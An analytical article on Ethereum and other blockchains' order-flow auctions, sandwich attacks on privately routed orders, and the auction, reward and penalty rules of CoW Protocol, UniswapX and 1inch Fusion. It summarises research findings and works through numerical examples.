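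But some arrangements are explicit. *Refund rule*, another post on Flashbots' forum, describes "refund deals" in which a searcher offers a partner builder a large payment. The builder uses as little of it as possible to win the block, and the searcher gets the rest back.

Channels can also favour a builder they own. Flashbots' default setting sends orders only to its own builder. Pahari and Canidio found 19 transactions that began with one builder and spread to others before the same auction ended. Most had come through Flashbots' channel, and Pahari and Canidio infer that Flashbots' builder released them once it was unlikely to win. The longer a user's order stays only with a builder that is about to lose, the greater the risk that it misses the next block.

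In theory, order-flow auctions can widen the gap between builders. *Analysis of the Order Flow Auction under Proposer-Builder Separation on Blockchain* (2025) models two players who bid both for a user's order and for the right to build the block. In one example, a player who can extract twice as much MEV as the other earns more than four times as much.

### Stockbrokers sell orders too

Many US stockbrokers send customers' orders to wholesalers, large trading firms that fill the orders themselves and pay the brokers for them. This is called *payment for order flow*.

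Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, placed about 85,000 simultaneous market orders through six accounts at five brokers to test the prices customers receive. The average cost of buying and then selling a stock, excluding commissions, ranged from 0.07 percent in the best account to 0.46 percent in the worst. Wholesalers systematically gave different brokers' customers different prices for the same trade. The payments brokers received could not explain the size of these differences.

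Defenders of the practice argue that it pays for commission-free trading. Wholesalers can also afford to offer small investors better prices than the public exchanges, because these investors are less likely to know something that will soon move the price. Order-flow auctions have a similar defence. Someone will usually take a profitable back-run anyway, and without an auction the user would get none of the proceeds. Payments to wallets can also help keep them free to use.

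Critics object that whoever chooses the route has a financial interest in the choice, while the customer cannot see how another route would have done. A wallet that keeps 60 percent of a user's tip has a reason to use the channel that allows this, even if the order takes longer. Disclosing the payment would reveal the conflict of interest, but the brokerage experiment suggests that it would not tell users which route gives the best price. To learn that, they would need regular tests with identical orders, run by someone with no stake in the result.

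## Do private channels keep orders safe?

On Ethereum, private channels make sandwich attacks much rarer but do not stop them. Mancino and Rezzoli examined transactions from November and December 2024, treating an order as private if an archive of the public mempool had no record of it before it reached a block. Their counts imply that attackers sandwiched about one in 30 public swaps and one in 2,800 private swaps. Private channels probably protect ordinary users less than this gap suggests, because many private swaps come from professional traders, whose orders are harder to exploit.

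Mancino and Rezzoli confirmed 2,932 private attacks, which hit 3,126 orders and cost users about $409,000. The median loss was $26.85. A single bot, which the block explorer Etherscan associates with jaredfromsubway.eth, carried out nearly 65 percent of the attacks, and one user was attacked 28 times. The dollar figures, from the transaction-labeling service ZeroMEV, are rough. The largest recorded profit is $37,965 and the largest recorded loss only $2,745, although an attacker cannot normally earn more than the victims lose.

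Heimbach and colleagues searched six blockchains for attacks on protected orders between July 2023 and June 2026. On Ethereum, they looked at orders sent through private channels. The other five chains have designs that limit who can see an order early or who can jump ahead of it.

### Telling an attack from ordinary trading

To avoid counting busy traders who happen to buy and sell around a stranger's trade, Heimbach and colleagues applied three rules. First, a trader must buy in a pool, another wallet must trade in the same direction, and the first trader must then sell. On most of the chains, the amount sold must match the amount bought to within 1 percent, and the sale must come within five blocks. Second, each transaction can have only one role, so a victim's trade cannot also count as an attacker's. Third, only persistent bots count, meaning those with at least 100 sandwiches, of which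 at least 60 percent made money before fees. As in their count of public attacks, sandwiches must also make up at least a quarter of the bot's trades.

| Chain | Intended protection | Attacks | Bots | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Orders go only to the next few block producers | 28,042,725 | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Orders execute in order of arrival | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
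| Ethereum | Private channels | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | One operator receives all orders | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | One operator receives all orders | 0 | 0 | – |
| Monad | Orders go only to the next few block producers | 0 | 0 | – |

The Solana total depends heavily on the third rule. It would be 34.9 million if sandwiches had to make up only 10 percent of a bot's trades, and 15.6 million if they had to make up 60 percent. The Ethereum total is the same at any threshold between 25 and 60 percent.

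The study found no bots on Arbitrum or Monad, even with looser thresholds, but this does not show that their designs are safe. Arbitrum works much like Base, and Monad much like Solana. Monad had been running for only seven months when the data ended, whereas Solana's first attack in the data came in August 2023, more than three years after its launch in March 2020. Two of the study's authors had employers with an interest in the results. Heimbach worked for Category Labs, which develops Monad, and Öz worked for Flashbots, which runs one of the Ethereum auctions in the study.

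Attacks on private Ethereum orders are less precise than those on public ones. In the public mempool, an attacker usually places one trade directly before the victim's and another directly after it. In attacks on private orders, the median gap was 58 transactions before the victim's trade and 131 after, and almost half of the attacks spanned more than one block. The attacker apparently knew that an order was coming but not exactly where it would land. About 8 percent of these attacks lost money even before fees, compared with 1 percent of attacks on public orders, usually because someone else traded in the same pool before the attacker could sell.

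### Which part of the private route leaks?

The seven Ethereum bots probably belong to one operator. Their code is similar, the same accounts funded or deployed them, and six of them ran one after another, each taking over from the last within a week.

Builders were an obvious possible source of the leak because they can read the private orders they receive. If one builder were the source, its blocks should contain far more than their share of the attacks, but no builder's blocks did. Titan, the largest builder, built 47.7 percent of blocks and had between 1.13 and 1.24 times its proportional share of attacks in the months examined. This makes a leak at a single builder unlikely, though a builder could also have leaked an order that ended up in a rival's block.

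Heimbach and colleagues then compared the victims with records from the order-flow auctions and found that 62.7 percent of the victims appeared in at least one auction's data.

Of these orders, 28.3 percent appeared in both MEV-Share and MEV Blocker. MEV-Share withholds details of orders and MEV Blocker adds fake ones, but a searcher who watches both may be able to recognise the same order in each and learn more than either reveals alone. Wallets sometimes send an order through several services to get it executed sooner or to earn a larger refund, but this can weaken the protection each service would give alone.

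Blink appeared in the records of 62.2 percent of matched victims, and for about half of those victims it was the only auction recorded. Blink shows approved searchers the whole order, so an attacker among them would not have needed to combine sources. In nine out of ten Blink-only cases, the order was the only one sandwiched, so it is unlikely that the attacker was targeting someone else.

A match proves that an auction's searchers could have seen the order before it executed, but not that one of them attacked it or passed it on, because the order may also have been visible elsewhere. Heimbach and colleagues also give no comparable figure for private orders that nobody attacked. If most private orders pass through auctions, most attacked orders will too, whatever the source of the leak.

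The Blink evidence has another weakness. Blink does not publish its order flow, so the records came from BuilderNet through Flashbots, which runs a competing auction, and they begin only in August 2025. The bots active in 2024 have no recorded Blink victims. Heimbach and colleagues interpret the later increase as a sign that the operator adapted to new auctions, but the missing records could produce the same pattern.

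Most victims had little to gain from an auction. A back-run usually needs a second market, and 68.1 percent of the victims had traded in the only active pool for their pair of tokens. In the 31,259 cases suitable for simulation, the researchers ruled out a profitable back-run for 62.1 percent and found a direct one that covered its network fees for only 1.5 percent. These users had accepted the risk of showing their orders to searchers for a refund they were very unlikely to get. Heimbach and colleagues suggest that auctions should withhold orders for tokens that trade in only one pool.

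### Orders exposed by discarded blocks

A private order can also become public by accident. Ethereum occasionally discards a block, usually because it arrived too late for enough validators to vote for it. By then the network has already broadcast the block, so anyone can read its private orders before another block includes them.

Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private swaps that became visible in this way between January 2024 and June 2026 in the discarded blocks they examined. Attackers sandwiched 2,875 of them, about 5 percent, when the swaps entered the chain. These cases are in addition to the 30,607 in the table. There were probably more, since the researchers could recover the contents of only about two thirds of the discarded blocks. They could not tell whether anyone had caused a block to fail on purpose.

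The attackers' profit depended on how many of them could see the order. Most of the exposed orders that were attacked had also reappeared in the public mempool, where many bots compete. Fees took 76 percent of the gross profit from those attacks, and the median attacker kept one cent. When attackers could find the order only in the discarded block, fees took 11 percent and the median attacker kept $37.

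### Why the later study counts fewer attacks

For November and December 2024, Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer private sandwiches than the 2,932 that Mancino and Rezzoli reported. Both studies used the same public archive of the mempool, which had outages. An order broadcast publicly during an outage is missing from the archive and so looks private. Heimbach and colleagues left out hours with poor data and checked the remaining orders against Flashbots' internal records. Mancino and Rezzoli describe their figures as lower bounds, but mistaking public orders for private ones would push the count up.

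The choice of bots also matters. On Ethereum, Heimbach and colleagues added a fourth requirement, that at least 66 percent of a bot's sandwiches hit only private orders. Without it, 31 bots would have qualified instead of seven. The bot that dominates Mancino and Rezzoli's count would almost certainly fail this test, because it mainly attacks public orders. Of the seven that passed, one stopped in November 2024 and the next did not start until August 2025, so the later study has almost nothing to count in those two months. Its stricter method removes public orders that only looked private, but it also leaves out private orders attacked by bots that usually target public ones.

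### First come, first served

Tron, unlike the other chains, keeps a public mempool and processes transactions first come, first served, so an attacker who sees a user's order should already be too late to get ahead of it.

The attacks were spread fairly evenly across Tron's block producers, so a dishonest producer is an unlikely explanation. Heimbach and colleagues think the bots are simply faster. An order takes time to travel across the network, so a bot that spots it early and has a faster connection can get its own transaction to the producer first. The pattern fits this explanation, but the data do not include when each transaction arrived. Nine of the twelve bots appear to share an operator, since a single wallet funded all nine and no two of them attacked the same pool.

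Tron's founder, Justin Sun, has said that the system stops about 98 percent of front-running and that the remaining bots mostly fail. Heimbach and colleagues dispute this because each bot profited on 74 to 96 percent of its sandwiches. But their method detects only completed sandwiches. It misses attempts in which the bot's purchase lands after the user's order, so these success rates don't measure what share of attempts Tron blocks.

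### Rollups with a single operator

Base and Arbitrum are *rollups*, cheaper blockchains that process transactions themselves and record the results on Ethereum. Each has a single operator, the *sequencer*, that receives every order and decides the sequence, so other traders should not see an order before it executes.

The attacks on Base came in three short bursts. For 16 days in August 2023, one bot placed its trades closely around its victims' trades and copied the fees they had chosen. Base disclosed at the time that some services that accept users' transactions were exposing pending orders. The bot's activity began and ended with that incident, so the leak was probably how it saw its victims' orders.

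In February 2025, another bot repeatedly bought tokens shortly before three wallets did. It needed no leak because the wallets were buying a newly created token about every two minutes, each time for a similar amount. The wallets and the accounts that created the tokens got their money from the same source, so these victims seem to have been part of an automated scheme.

The third burst, in April 2026, accounts for about three quarters of the attacks on Base. Many of the victims again traded on a regular schedule, but the bots also matched the fees of a few victims who followed no pattern, which would be hard by prediction alone. Heimbach and colleagues could not determine whether the attackers had seen those orders in advance or shared a system with the traders. The median profit was 16 cents per attack.

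These results may seem to conflict with *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which found no sustained or economically meaningful sandwiching on five rollups, including Base and Arbitrum, between January and September 2025. An initial search for cases where the same party traded before and after someone else in the same block produced more than 54,000 candidates, nearly all of them on Base.

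They then tested whether the candidates made economic sense. In a real sandwich, the attacker sells about as much as they bought, and the size of the attack depends on the size of the victim's order. About 95 percent of the candidates failed these checks. The median candidate lost between $0.44 and $2.23 after fees, depending on the rollup. Sandwich patterns made up a tiny share of the transactions of the typical bot behind the candidates, so most were probably accidental results of ordinary arbitrage.

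Gogol and colleagues also explain why deliberate attacks would rarely be profitable. Sequencers do not offer the bundles that attackers use on Ethereum, and they estimate that an attacker's trades would land correctly around the victim's only 5 to 20 percent of the time. At those odds, an attack is generally profitable only if the victim trades at least $1,500 to $3,000. The median victim among the Base candidates traded about $1,200.

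The two studies hardly overlap. Gogol and colleagues looked only for attacks within single blocks, and the only burst in the months they covered, in February 2025, consisted entirely of attacks that spanned several blocks. In both studies, Arbitrum had no persistent attackers, and counting every sandwich-shaped pattern greatly exaggerated the problem. Two of the rollup study's four authors worked for Zircuit, which runs a rollup, but they do not claim that the design is inherently safe. They attribute the absence of attacks to hidden orders and small trades, and warn that order-flow auctions could bring sandwiching back. According to Heimbach and colleagues, such auctions already operate on Base and Arbitrum and may give searchers the complete signed order.

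### Solana: the attacks outlast each remedy

Solana's validators take turns as *leader*, the validator that produces the next few blocks. The network forwards an order to the upcoming leaders instead of broadcasting it to everyone, so the order's secrecy depends on those few validators.

Jito Labs, which makes software for Solana validators, had created an exception to this arrangement by offering validators a shared mempool that briefly held incoming orders where traders could see them. Jito's terms of service had long banned front-running there, but traders did it anyway, according to CoinDesk's *Solana Client Developer Jito Ends 'Mempool' Function* (2024). The company tried to filter out sandwich attacks, but this became "a cat-and-mouse game" with the attackers. Attacks had reached about 125,000 a day shortly before Jito closed the mempool on March 8, 2024.

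Other shared mempools remained. In June 2024, the Solana Foundation, which supports the network's development, removed validators from a programme that subsidises them by assigning them tokens as *stake*. A validator with more stake gets more turns as leader and earns more. SolanaFloor's *Solana Foundation Defends Users Against Sandwich Attacks* (2024) quotes a foundation official as saying that the foundation was still detecting operators who took part in mempools that allowed sandwich attacks. The foundation removed 32 validators with 1.5 million SOL, Solana's currency, according to ForkLog's *Majority of Blocked Solana Validators Were Russian, Reports Suggest*. They lost the subsidy but could continue as validators.

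Two large *stake pools*, which spread their customers' tokens across many validators, took similar steps. In February 2025, Marinade barred validators from the auction in which they compete for its stake. SolanaFloor's *Marinade DAO Proposes Blocklisting 73 Validators to Combat Sandwich Attacks on Solana* (2025) describes the list put to a vote. In October 2025, Jito's pool dropped 15 more validators. CryptoRank's *Jito bans 15 additional validators after data emerges of widespread sandwich attacks* reports that researchers had found suspicious transactions at 23 validators, and that six of these received subsidies from the Solana Foundation more than a year after the foundation's own purge.

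Heimbach and colleagues divide their Solana data at these four events. In the table, a validator is "over-represented" if more than 1.5 times as many attacks occurred during its turns as its share of blocks would predict.

| Period | Attacks per day | Share in turns of over-represented validators | Share spread over several blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jito mempool open, from July 2023 | 9,000 | 50% | 39% |
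| Mempool closed, from March 2024 | 28,000 | 7% | 13% |
| After the Solana Foundation's removals, from June 2024 | 46,000 | 16% | 15% |
| After Marinade's removals, from February 2025 | 26,000 | 9% | 79% |
| After Jito's removals, from October 2025 | 20,000 | 2% | 96% |

The share of attacks in over-represented validators' turns fell from 50 to 2 percent, but most of that drop came when the mempool closed, before the first removals. After the Solana Foundation acted, both the share and the daily number of attacks rose. The later removals coincided with fewer attacks and a change in method. Bots stopped trading directly around their victims and spread each attack over different validators' blocks. Such attacks are harder to blame on any one validator, so the final 2 percent may partly reflect the new method rather than better behaviour.

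Removed validators could also come back. *Introduction of a New Penalty Mechanism for Sandwich Attackers*, a proposal on Marinade's forum, claims that some kept their stake in the system and that others set up new validators under new identities. Marinade's *Blacklist Policy* now provides for automatic blacklisting without warning and a one-time charge against the validator's deposit.

Jito's rules show how hard it is to choose a threshold. Its early blacklists each took weeks to approve, so Jito DAO's *JIP-22* set up a standing committee and a formula. A validator loses its stake from the pool if its sandwich rate over ten *epochs* (about two days each) exceeds the higher of 25 percent and twice the network's median. The first wave under the formula removed 28 validators. One forum member asked why the limit was so generous, since validators who do not sandwich deliberately would be unlikely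 to stay above even 10 percent for long. Jito DAO's *Jito Blacklisting Policy* lets validators leave the blacklist if they run the organisation's new block-building system for at least three epochs and promise to keep running it.

By 2025, victims had become concentrated among users of particular trading applications. Users of Axiom, a website that prepares and submits trades for them, made up 41.4 percent of all victims in the second quarter of 2025 and more than 37 percent in each later quarter. These shares were between 13 and 21 times Axiom's share of swaps. Some of these users may have been caught in attacks aimed at someone else, but even in sandwiches with only one user, Axiom's share of victims was typically about eight times its share of swaps.

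This might mean that orders leak from the trading applications or from the services that carry them. It might also be because people use these applications to trade many obscure tokens with shallow pools, which attract attackers however the order is sent. Heimbach and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

Jito lets applications mark an order to prevent anyone in the same bundle from trading ahead of it, and 98.5 percent of Axiom's victims since April 2025 had this marker on their orders. But the marker works only inside Jito's bundles, and just 16.5 percent of the sandwiches on these orders included the payment that normally accompanies a bundle. Most of the attacks therefore seem to have reached the leader by another route.

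Axiom's strictest setting also limits which validators receive the order. Helius, a Solana infrastructure company, warns in its *Solana MEV Report* that such whitelists can slow transactions and partly close an open network, and describes them as a last resort.

### Do victims notice?

Mancino and Rezzoli also followed 36,205 Ethereum addresses for 60 days after their first recorded public sandwich attack. Many traded again on the same day, often within hours. The paper reports that about 7.5 percent made no further transaction during the 60 days, though its counts imply 5.8 percent. After repeated attacks, the share that stopped was 1 to 2 percent.

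Within the 60 days, 37.2 percent used a private channel for the first time. Among people attacked seven times, 54 percent did. Mancino and Rezzoli interpret this as learning. But private transactions rose across Ethereum during the study, from 31.8 percent of the total in November 2024 to 50.1 percent in February 2025, and the study has no comparison group of traders who had not been attacked. Some victims would have switched anyway, perhaps because their wallet changed its default. Frequent victims also trade more often, which gives them more chances to use a private channel for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

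People who switched had lost about as much as people who did not, which is hard to explain if victims were checking their trades and reacting to what they found. The quick return to trading is also consistent with victims not noticing their losses, but nobody asked them whether they had noticed, and there are other possible explanations. Some of these addresses may be automated, and an experienced trader may treat an occasional loss of $20 or $30 as a cost of doing business.

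## How do solver auctions pick a winner, and what can the winner keep?

How much a user receives above the limit price depends on how solvers compete for the order. CoW Protocol, UniswapX and 1inch Fusion run very different auctions, and all three changed their rules in 2025 or 2026. This section describes the rules as of late 2026.

### CoW Protocol's combinatorial auction

A solver bids on CoW by submitting *solutions*, which list orders and the exact amounts each user would pay and receive. CoW Protocol's *What is solving?* defines the score of each order as

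score = user's surplus + protocol fee

converted into a common currency, which is ETH on Ethereum. Suppose a user sells 1 ETH with a limit of 1,980 USDC, and a solver offers 1,995 after a protocol fee of 0.40. The surplus is 15 USDC and the score is 15.40 USDC, or 0.0077 ETH at 2,000 USDC per ETH.

Solvers can bid on single orders or on groups that are cheaper to settle together, for example because one user is buying what another is selling. CoW used to pick one winner per auction. In April 2025, *CIP-67* (Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues, 2025) proposed the current *fair combinatorial auction*, in which several solvers can win different orders.

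According to *Combinatorial Auctions*, a research note on CoW's forum, the auctioneer finds the best single bid for each order, then discards any group bid that would give one of its orders less than its best single bid. From the remaining bids, it picks the combination with the highest total score. If the best single bids on orders A and B are worth 10 each, a group bid that gives A 9 and B 15 fails this fairness filter. A group bid that gives A 11 and B 12 passes and wins.

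CoW's own servers pick the winner. According to CoW Protocol's *Solver competition rules*, the on-chain settlement contract enforces only the limit price, not the winning bid. CoW's staff check settlements afterwards, and CoW DAO can confiscate a solver's deposit.

The winner chooses its route and when to settle before the deadline. A July 2025 copy of MEV Blocker's *competition rules* set that deadline at three blocks on Ethereum, or about 36 seconds. If the trade yields more than the solver bid, the excess stays in the settlement contract, and if it yields less, the contract's reserves cover the gap. Every week, CoW pays each solver its net gain or bills it for its net loss, according to CoW Protocol's *Solver competition accounting process*. The user therefore gets the price in the bid, and the solver gains or loses from any later price change.

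### What CoW pays its solvers

CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards* gives the formula for the winner's reward:

reward = total score − score without this solver − unsettled score

CoW finds the middle term by removing the solver's bids from those that passed the fairness filter and picking the best combination again. The last term is the score of any orders the solver won but did not settle in time.

Suppose three solvers bid 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05 ETH on a 100 ETH order. If the highest bidder settles, its reward is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 ETH before the cap. On Ethereum, the cap is half of the protocol fee on the trades that the solver settled in that auction. The cap was originally a flat 0.012 ETH, according to the discussion of *CIP-74*. In December 2025, *CIP-74* introduced a general fee of 2 basis points and tied the cap to fees. In 2026, *CIP-85* lowered the cap from the whole fee to half.

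With a 2 bp fee, the protocol collects 0.02 ETH from the order, so the winner gets 0.01 ETH instead of 0.02. On some smaller chains the cap is still the whole fee, so the winner could keep the full 0.02 ETH.

If the runner-up had bid 0.095 ETH, the reward would have been only 0.005 ETH. The unused 0.005 ETH would have gone into a weekly budget for *consistency rewards*, which also go to solvers that bid well but lose. Since June 30, 2026, the solvers that bid on an ordinary market order have split one point in proportion to the surplus they offered. After the 0.02 ETH fee, the surpluses in the example are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.03 ETH, which earn 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18 points. CoW multiplies each solver's weekly points by the share of its wins that it settled on time, then divides the budget accordingly.

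Solvers also earn money for quotes. The August 2025 rule that tied these payments to later execution no longer applies. CoW now sets aside about 10 percent of its revenue for the five quotes closest to each order's final price, and weights them by the inverse square of the error. A quote that misses by 1 bp, whether too high or too low, earns four times as much as one that misses by 2 bp.

### Why honest bids should pay

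The reward formula resembles a *second-price auction*, in which the runner-up's bid determines what the winner gains. Suppose the highest bidder can produce a score of 0.10 ETH after its costs, and its best rival bids 0.08 ETH. If the highest bidder bids less than 0.10 ETH and wins, it keeps the difference from the trade. If it bids more than 0.10 ETH, it has to pay the difference itself.

| Bid (ETH) | Gain or loss on the trade | Total income without a cap | Total income with a 0.01 cap |
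|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.07 (loses) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a cap, every winning bid earns 0.02 ETH. Bidding below 0.10 gains nothing and risks losing the order. Bidding above 0.10 changes the outcome only if a rival has bid more than 0.10, and then the solver loses money by winning. For example, if the rival bid 0.11, a bid of 0.12 would earn a reward of 0.01 but lose 0.02 on the trade. So the solver should bid 0.10 whatever its rivals do.

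This logic no longer holds under the cap. The solver doubles its income by bidding 0.09 ETH instead of 0.10, and the user receives 0.01 ETH less. The solver cannot see the rival's bid of 0.08, so it has to guess how low it can bid and still win. *Combinatorial Auctions* found that an earlier cap affected only about 9 percent of auctions.

The cap matters most when one solver can far outbid the others. As a participant in the *CIP-85* discussion pointed out, this tends to happen with obscure tokens, which few solvers can supply. A market maker with its own stock of such a token can bid well below the best price it could offer and still win, and outsiders cannot check what that best price was. The textbook argument also assumes that bidders know what winning is worth to them, but the value of the market maker's stock can change between the bid and the settlement.

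The fairness filter gives solvers another reason to misreport. In an example from *Combinatorial Auctions*, a solver can offer 11 for order A, which disqualifies a rival's group bid that gives A only 10. If the solver offers 10 instead, the rival's bid passes the filter and raises the total score from 41 to 46. The solver still wins a different order, and its reward rises from 2 to 7, while A's owner gets 10 instead of 11. This requires at least three orders in the same auction, and about 85 percent of batches had fewer when the note appeared.

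The argument for honest bidding also applies only to a single auction between separate firms. CoW's solvers compete in thousands of auctions, so they could learn that they all earn more if they all bid lower. And if one firm secretly owned the two highest bidders, it could withdraw the 0.08 bid and lower the other to 0.06. It would still beat the 0.05 bid and collect 0.01 as a reward and 0.04 from the trade, all at the user's expense.

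Consistency rewards could tempt a firm with two solvers to keep both bidding, because the losing solver also earns points. CoW limits this by setting a solver's success rate to zero if it wins nothing all week, so the second solver would have to win occasionally.

### UniswapX: a quote round and then a falling price

On UniswapX, a filler bids the amount of tokens it will deliver. Uniswap's *Auction Types* describes two rounds of quotes. When the user enters a swap, Uniswap Labs, the company behind the website, asks a group of approved market makers for a "soft" quote and compares the best one with the price in Uniswap's own pools. If the quote is better, the user signs an order that includes a minimum amount. The company's server then requests final "hard" quotes, and the highest bidder gets the exclusive right to fill the order for about 24 seconds on Ethereum.

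If the winner doesn't fill the order, a *Dutch auction* begins, in which the price gets steadily worse for the user until someone accepts it. The price starts at or slightly below the winner's quote and falls to the user's minimum over about a minute. Anyone can fill the order during this time, and if nobody does, it expires. Uniswap has since extended the quote round to Base and Arbitrum, where the exclusive period lasts only 2 to 4 seconds.

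Fillers earn only their margin on the trade and get no reward from the protocol. The winner has to deliver the amount it quoted, so each filler has a reason to quote only slightly more than it expects its rivals to offer.

In the Dutch auction, fillers gain by waiting. Suppose the price falls evenly from 100 units to 98 in 60 seconds. A filler that can supply 99.5 units breaks even after 15 seconds. If its closest rival can supply only 99.2, the filler could wait almost 24 seconds and keep nearly 0.3 units. But it doesn't know the rival's costs, and waiting longer makes it more likely to lose the order.

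The on-chain contract enforces the user's minimum and the falling price, but it cannot verify that Uniswap Labs chose the best quote. The company is also the *cosigner*, which sets the final price terms within the range the user signed. In older documentation, Uniswap explains that a dishonest auctioneer could give users the worst price in that range. It presents the cosigner as a safeguard because users can choose who fills that role, but Uniswap's website currently chooses Uniswap Labs for them.

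### 1inch Fusion: accepting a price instead of bidding

Fusion mainly uses a Dutch auction. According to 1inch, the order's price starts high for the user and falls towards a minimum. Resolvers, Fusion's solvers, bid by accepting the current price. They can fill part of an order, and 1inch recommends that they split orders into six to ten parts. The price also adjusts to network fees, which the resolver pays.

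Resolvers profit when the price falls below their costs. They can also save on fees by settling several orders together or matching users who want opposite trades. 1inch notes that each resolver uses closed-source software to decide which orders to fill and when.

The security company OpenZeppelin (2025) audited a Fusion settlement contract that applies the falling price and a timed list of permitted resolvers. Resolvers in an open Dutch auction don't have to fill an order early. In an earlier audit, OpenZeppelin (2024) noted that Fusion's design relies on enough competition among resolvers to give users good prices, and warned that strict entry requirements could undermine that competition.

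1inch loosened those requirements in October 2025. 1inch Foundation's *[1IP-89] Update to Resolver Access Requirements for Fusion Order Flow* removed the rule that resolvers must hold at least 5 percent of the voting power that comes from staking 1inch's token, and nobody voted against the proposal. Resolvers still have to pass identity and compliance checks. 1inch also lets approved resolvers bid in a private auction before the price begins to fall, if they meet agreed service standards.

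### The option to walk away

The winner of a CoW auction or a UniswapX quote round has a short time to trade at a fixed price. It can fill the order and keep the gain if the market moves in its favour, but may prefer not to fill it if the market moves the other way. Anoma's *Unpacking UniswapX* calls this a "free option", because the winner has paid nothing for the right to choose.

CoW charges winners a penalty for failing to settle. If the winner in the earlier example does not settle, the reward formula gives 0.10 − 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.08 ETH, a penalty of $160 at 2,000 USDC per ETH. But CoW caps penalties, and for most token pairs on Ethereum the cap is 1 bp of the order's value or $20, whichever is lower. For a 100 ETH order worth $200,000, both limits are $20.

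| Order size | Maximum penalty | Value of a 10 bp price move |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1 | $10 |
| $200,000 | $20 | $200 |
| $1 million | $20 | $1,000 |
| $10 million | $20 | $10,000 |

Suppose the price moves 10 bp against the solver after it wins the $200,000 order. If it settles, it loses $200 on the trade and receives a $20 reward, for a net loss of $180. If it walks away, it pays $20.

Walking away also lowers the solver's success rate and so its consistency reward, but one failure makes little difference. *CIP-85* estimated that consistency rewards on Ethereum would have totalled about 469 ETH over 12 weeks. A solver that received a tenth of these rewards and won 700 orders a week would lose roughly $11 from one more failure.

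CoW adds the penalty money to the consistency budget instead of giving it to the user, so a solver that receives 20 percent of the budget gets 20 percent of its own penalty back. The user's order may go into another auction, but by then the price has moved.

UniswapX suspends market makers instead of fining them. Under the formula in Uniswap's *Filler FAQ*, a market maker that fails to fill one order receives no quote requests for 15 minutes. The suspension grows by half for each additional failure in the same period and doubles with each consecutive offence. Busier market makers lose more business during a suspension, whatever the size of the order they abandoned.

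In Fusion's open auction, resolvers don't commit to filling orders in advance. If the market moves against them, they leave the order unfilled, and the user has to accept a lower price or let it expire.

### Why CoW keeps penalties low

Honest solvers fail too, because prices move and other transactions change the pools they planned to use. *Thoughts about second price auction in case of reverts*, a post on CoW's forum, found that winners failed in about 10 percent of auctions over two weeks.

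*How penalties affect bidding of solvers*, another forum post, explains how larger penalties would lower bids. Suppose a solver can produce a surplus S, settles successfully with probability p, and faces a runner-up's bid of r. With no caps, its expected profit from winning is

p(S − r) − (1 − p)r = pS − r

It should therefore bid pS. A solver that can produce 0.10 ETH and succeeds 90 percent of the time would bid only 0.09 and keep 0.01 to cover its penalties. If the maximum penalty is c, the best bid for a large order is

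S − c(1 − p)/p

If c is 0.01 ETH, the solver can bid 0.0989. On the $200,000 order, the lower penalty gives the user about $18 more when the trade succeeds. This calculation leaves out the cap on rewards, which would push bids down again.

But very low penalties for failing to settle encourage solvers to gamble. Suppose a solver can produce $100 of surplus and has a one-in-ten chance of a price jump that adds $500. If it always settles, it can promise up to $150, its average surplus, and break even. If it settles only after a jump and pays a $20 penalty otherwise, it can promise up to $420 and still break even. With that higher bid, it would probably win the auction, then fail to settle nine times out of ten. In this case, a maximum penalty of $50 or more would make the gamble no better than settling every time.

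CoW says it sets the penalties so that solvers are highly likely to settle when price moves are typical. Its staff can raise the limit to as much as 10 bp of an order's value. According to the forum post, solvers nevertheless seemed to overbid regularly and use their rewards to cover the losses.

Deliberate failures are hard to tell from accidents. One solver, Wraxyn, replied that 568 of its 5,000 wins had failed, 63 of them because CoW's standard software had submitted valid trades too late. The full penalty is also based on the assumption that the runner-up would have succeeded. The runner-up might well have failed too, since the probability of failure rose to about 80 percent in auctions where another solver had failed.

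*Dynamic Penalties for ePBS* suggests another approach to a similar problem, in which Ethereum block builders win an auction and then withhold the block. Penalties would start small, to spare honest builders, and rise sharply when failures became frequent.

### Can penalties for failure help users?

Resnick's *Contingent Fees in Order Flow Auctions* (2023) models a winner that must pay a fraction α of its bid b even if it doesn't execute the trade. The winner chooses to execute only if the trade is worth more than (1 − α)b. Raising α makes it abandon the trade less often but makes winning riskier.

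Watts, Sinesi and Greene (2025), in *Using "Failure Costs" to Guarantee Execution Quality*, propose to pay the penalty to the user and keep other solvers ready to step in. Their company, FastLane Labs, develops Atlas, an auction system that tries bids from highest to lowest within a single transaction until one succeeds. A solver that fails pays

(its bid − the successful bid) × its share of the computing capacity reserved for solvers

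If every solver fails, each pays its full bid multiplied by its share.

Suppose the solvers that bid 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05 ETH each reserve a third of the capacity. If the first fails and the second succeeds, the user receives 0.08 ETH from the second and 0.0067 ETH from the first. If all three fail, the trade doesn't happen, but the user receives 0.0767 ETH, the average of the bids. The auctioneer can promise this minimum as soon as bidding ends, because solvers must deposit enough money in advance to cover it.

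Watts and colleagues argue that this would also raise bids. A solver can still keep the whole gain if the price moves in its favour, but loses only part of its bid if it fails, so competition forces solvers to offer the user some of the expected gain. In the paper's simulations, the best bid was higher than the asset's current value and increased with the number of solvers and price volatility.

These results assume that each solver's valuation changes independently of the others'. Watts and colleagues acknowledge that real valuations move together and that their model probably overstates the bids. The overstatement could be large. In a simpler version of the model, two solvers make the same bid for a trade of fixed value, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time, and they can bid up to 99 percent of the trade's value without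 losing money on average. If one fails 80 percent of the time when the other does, as the CoW data suggest, both fail 8 percent of the time and the limit drops to 92 percent.

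## Does competition among solvers give users better prices?

Researchers judge solvers by *price improvement*, the percentage by which a user's result beats a benchmark. The same trade can count as a gain or a loss depending on the benchmark. For example, if a user sells 10 ETH and receives 19,990 USDC after all costs, the trade is a gain against a benchmark below 19,990 USDC and a loss against a higher one.

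| Benchmark | Benchmark result (USDC) | Price improvement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote shown before signing | 20,000 | −5 bp | It comes from the solvers |
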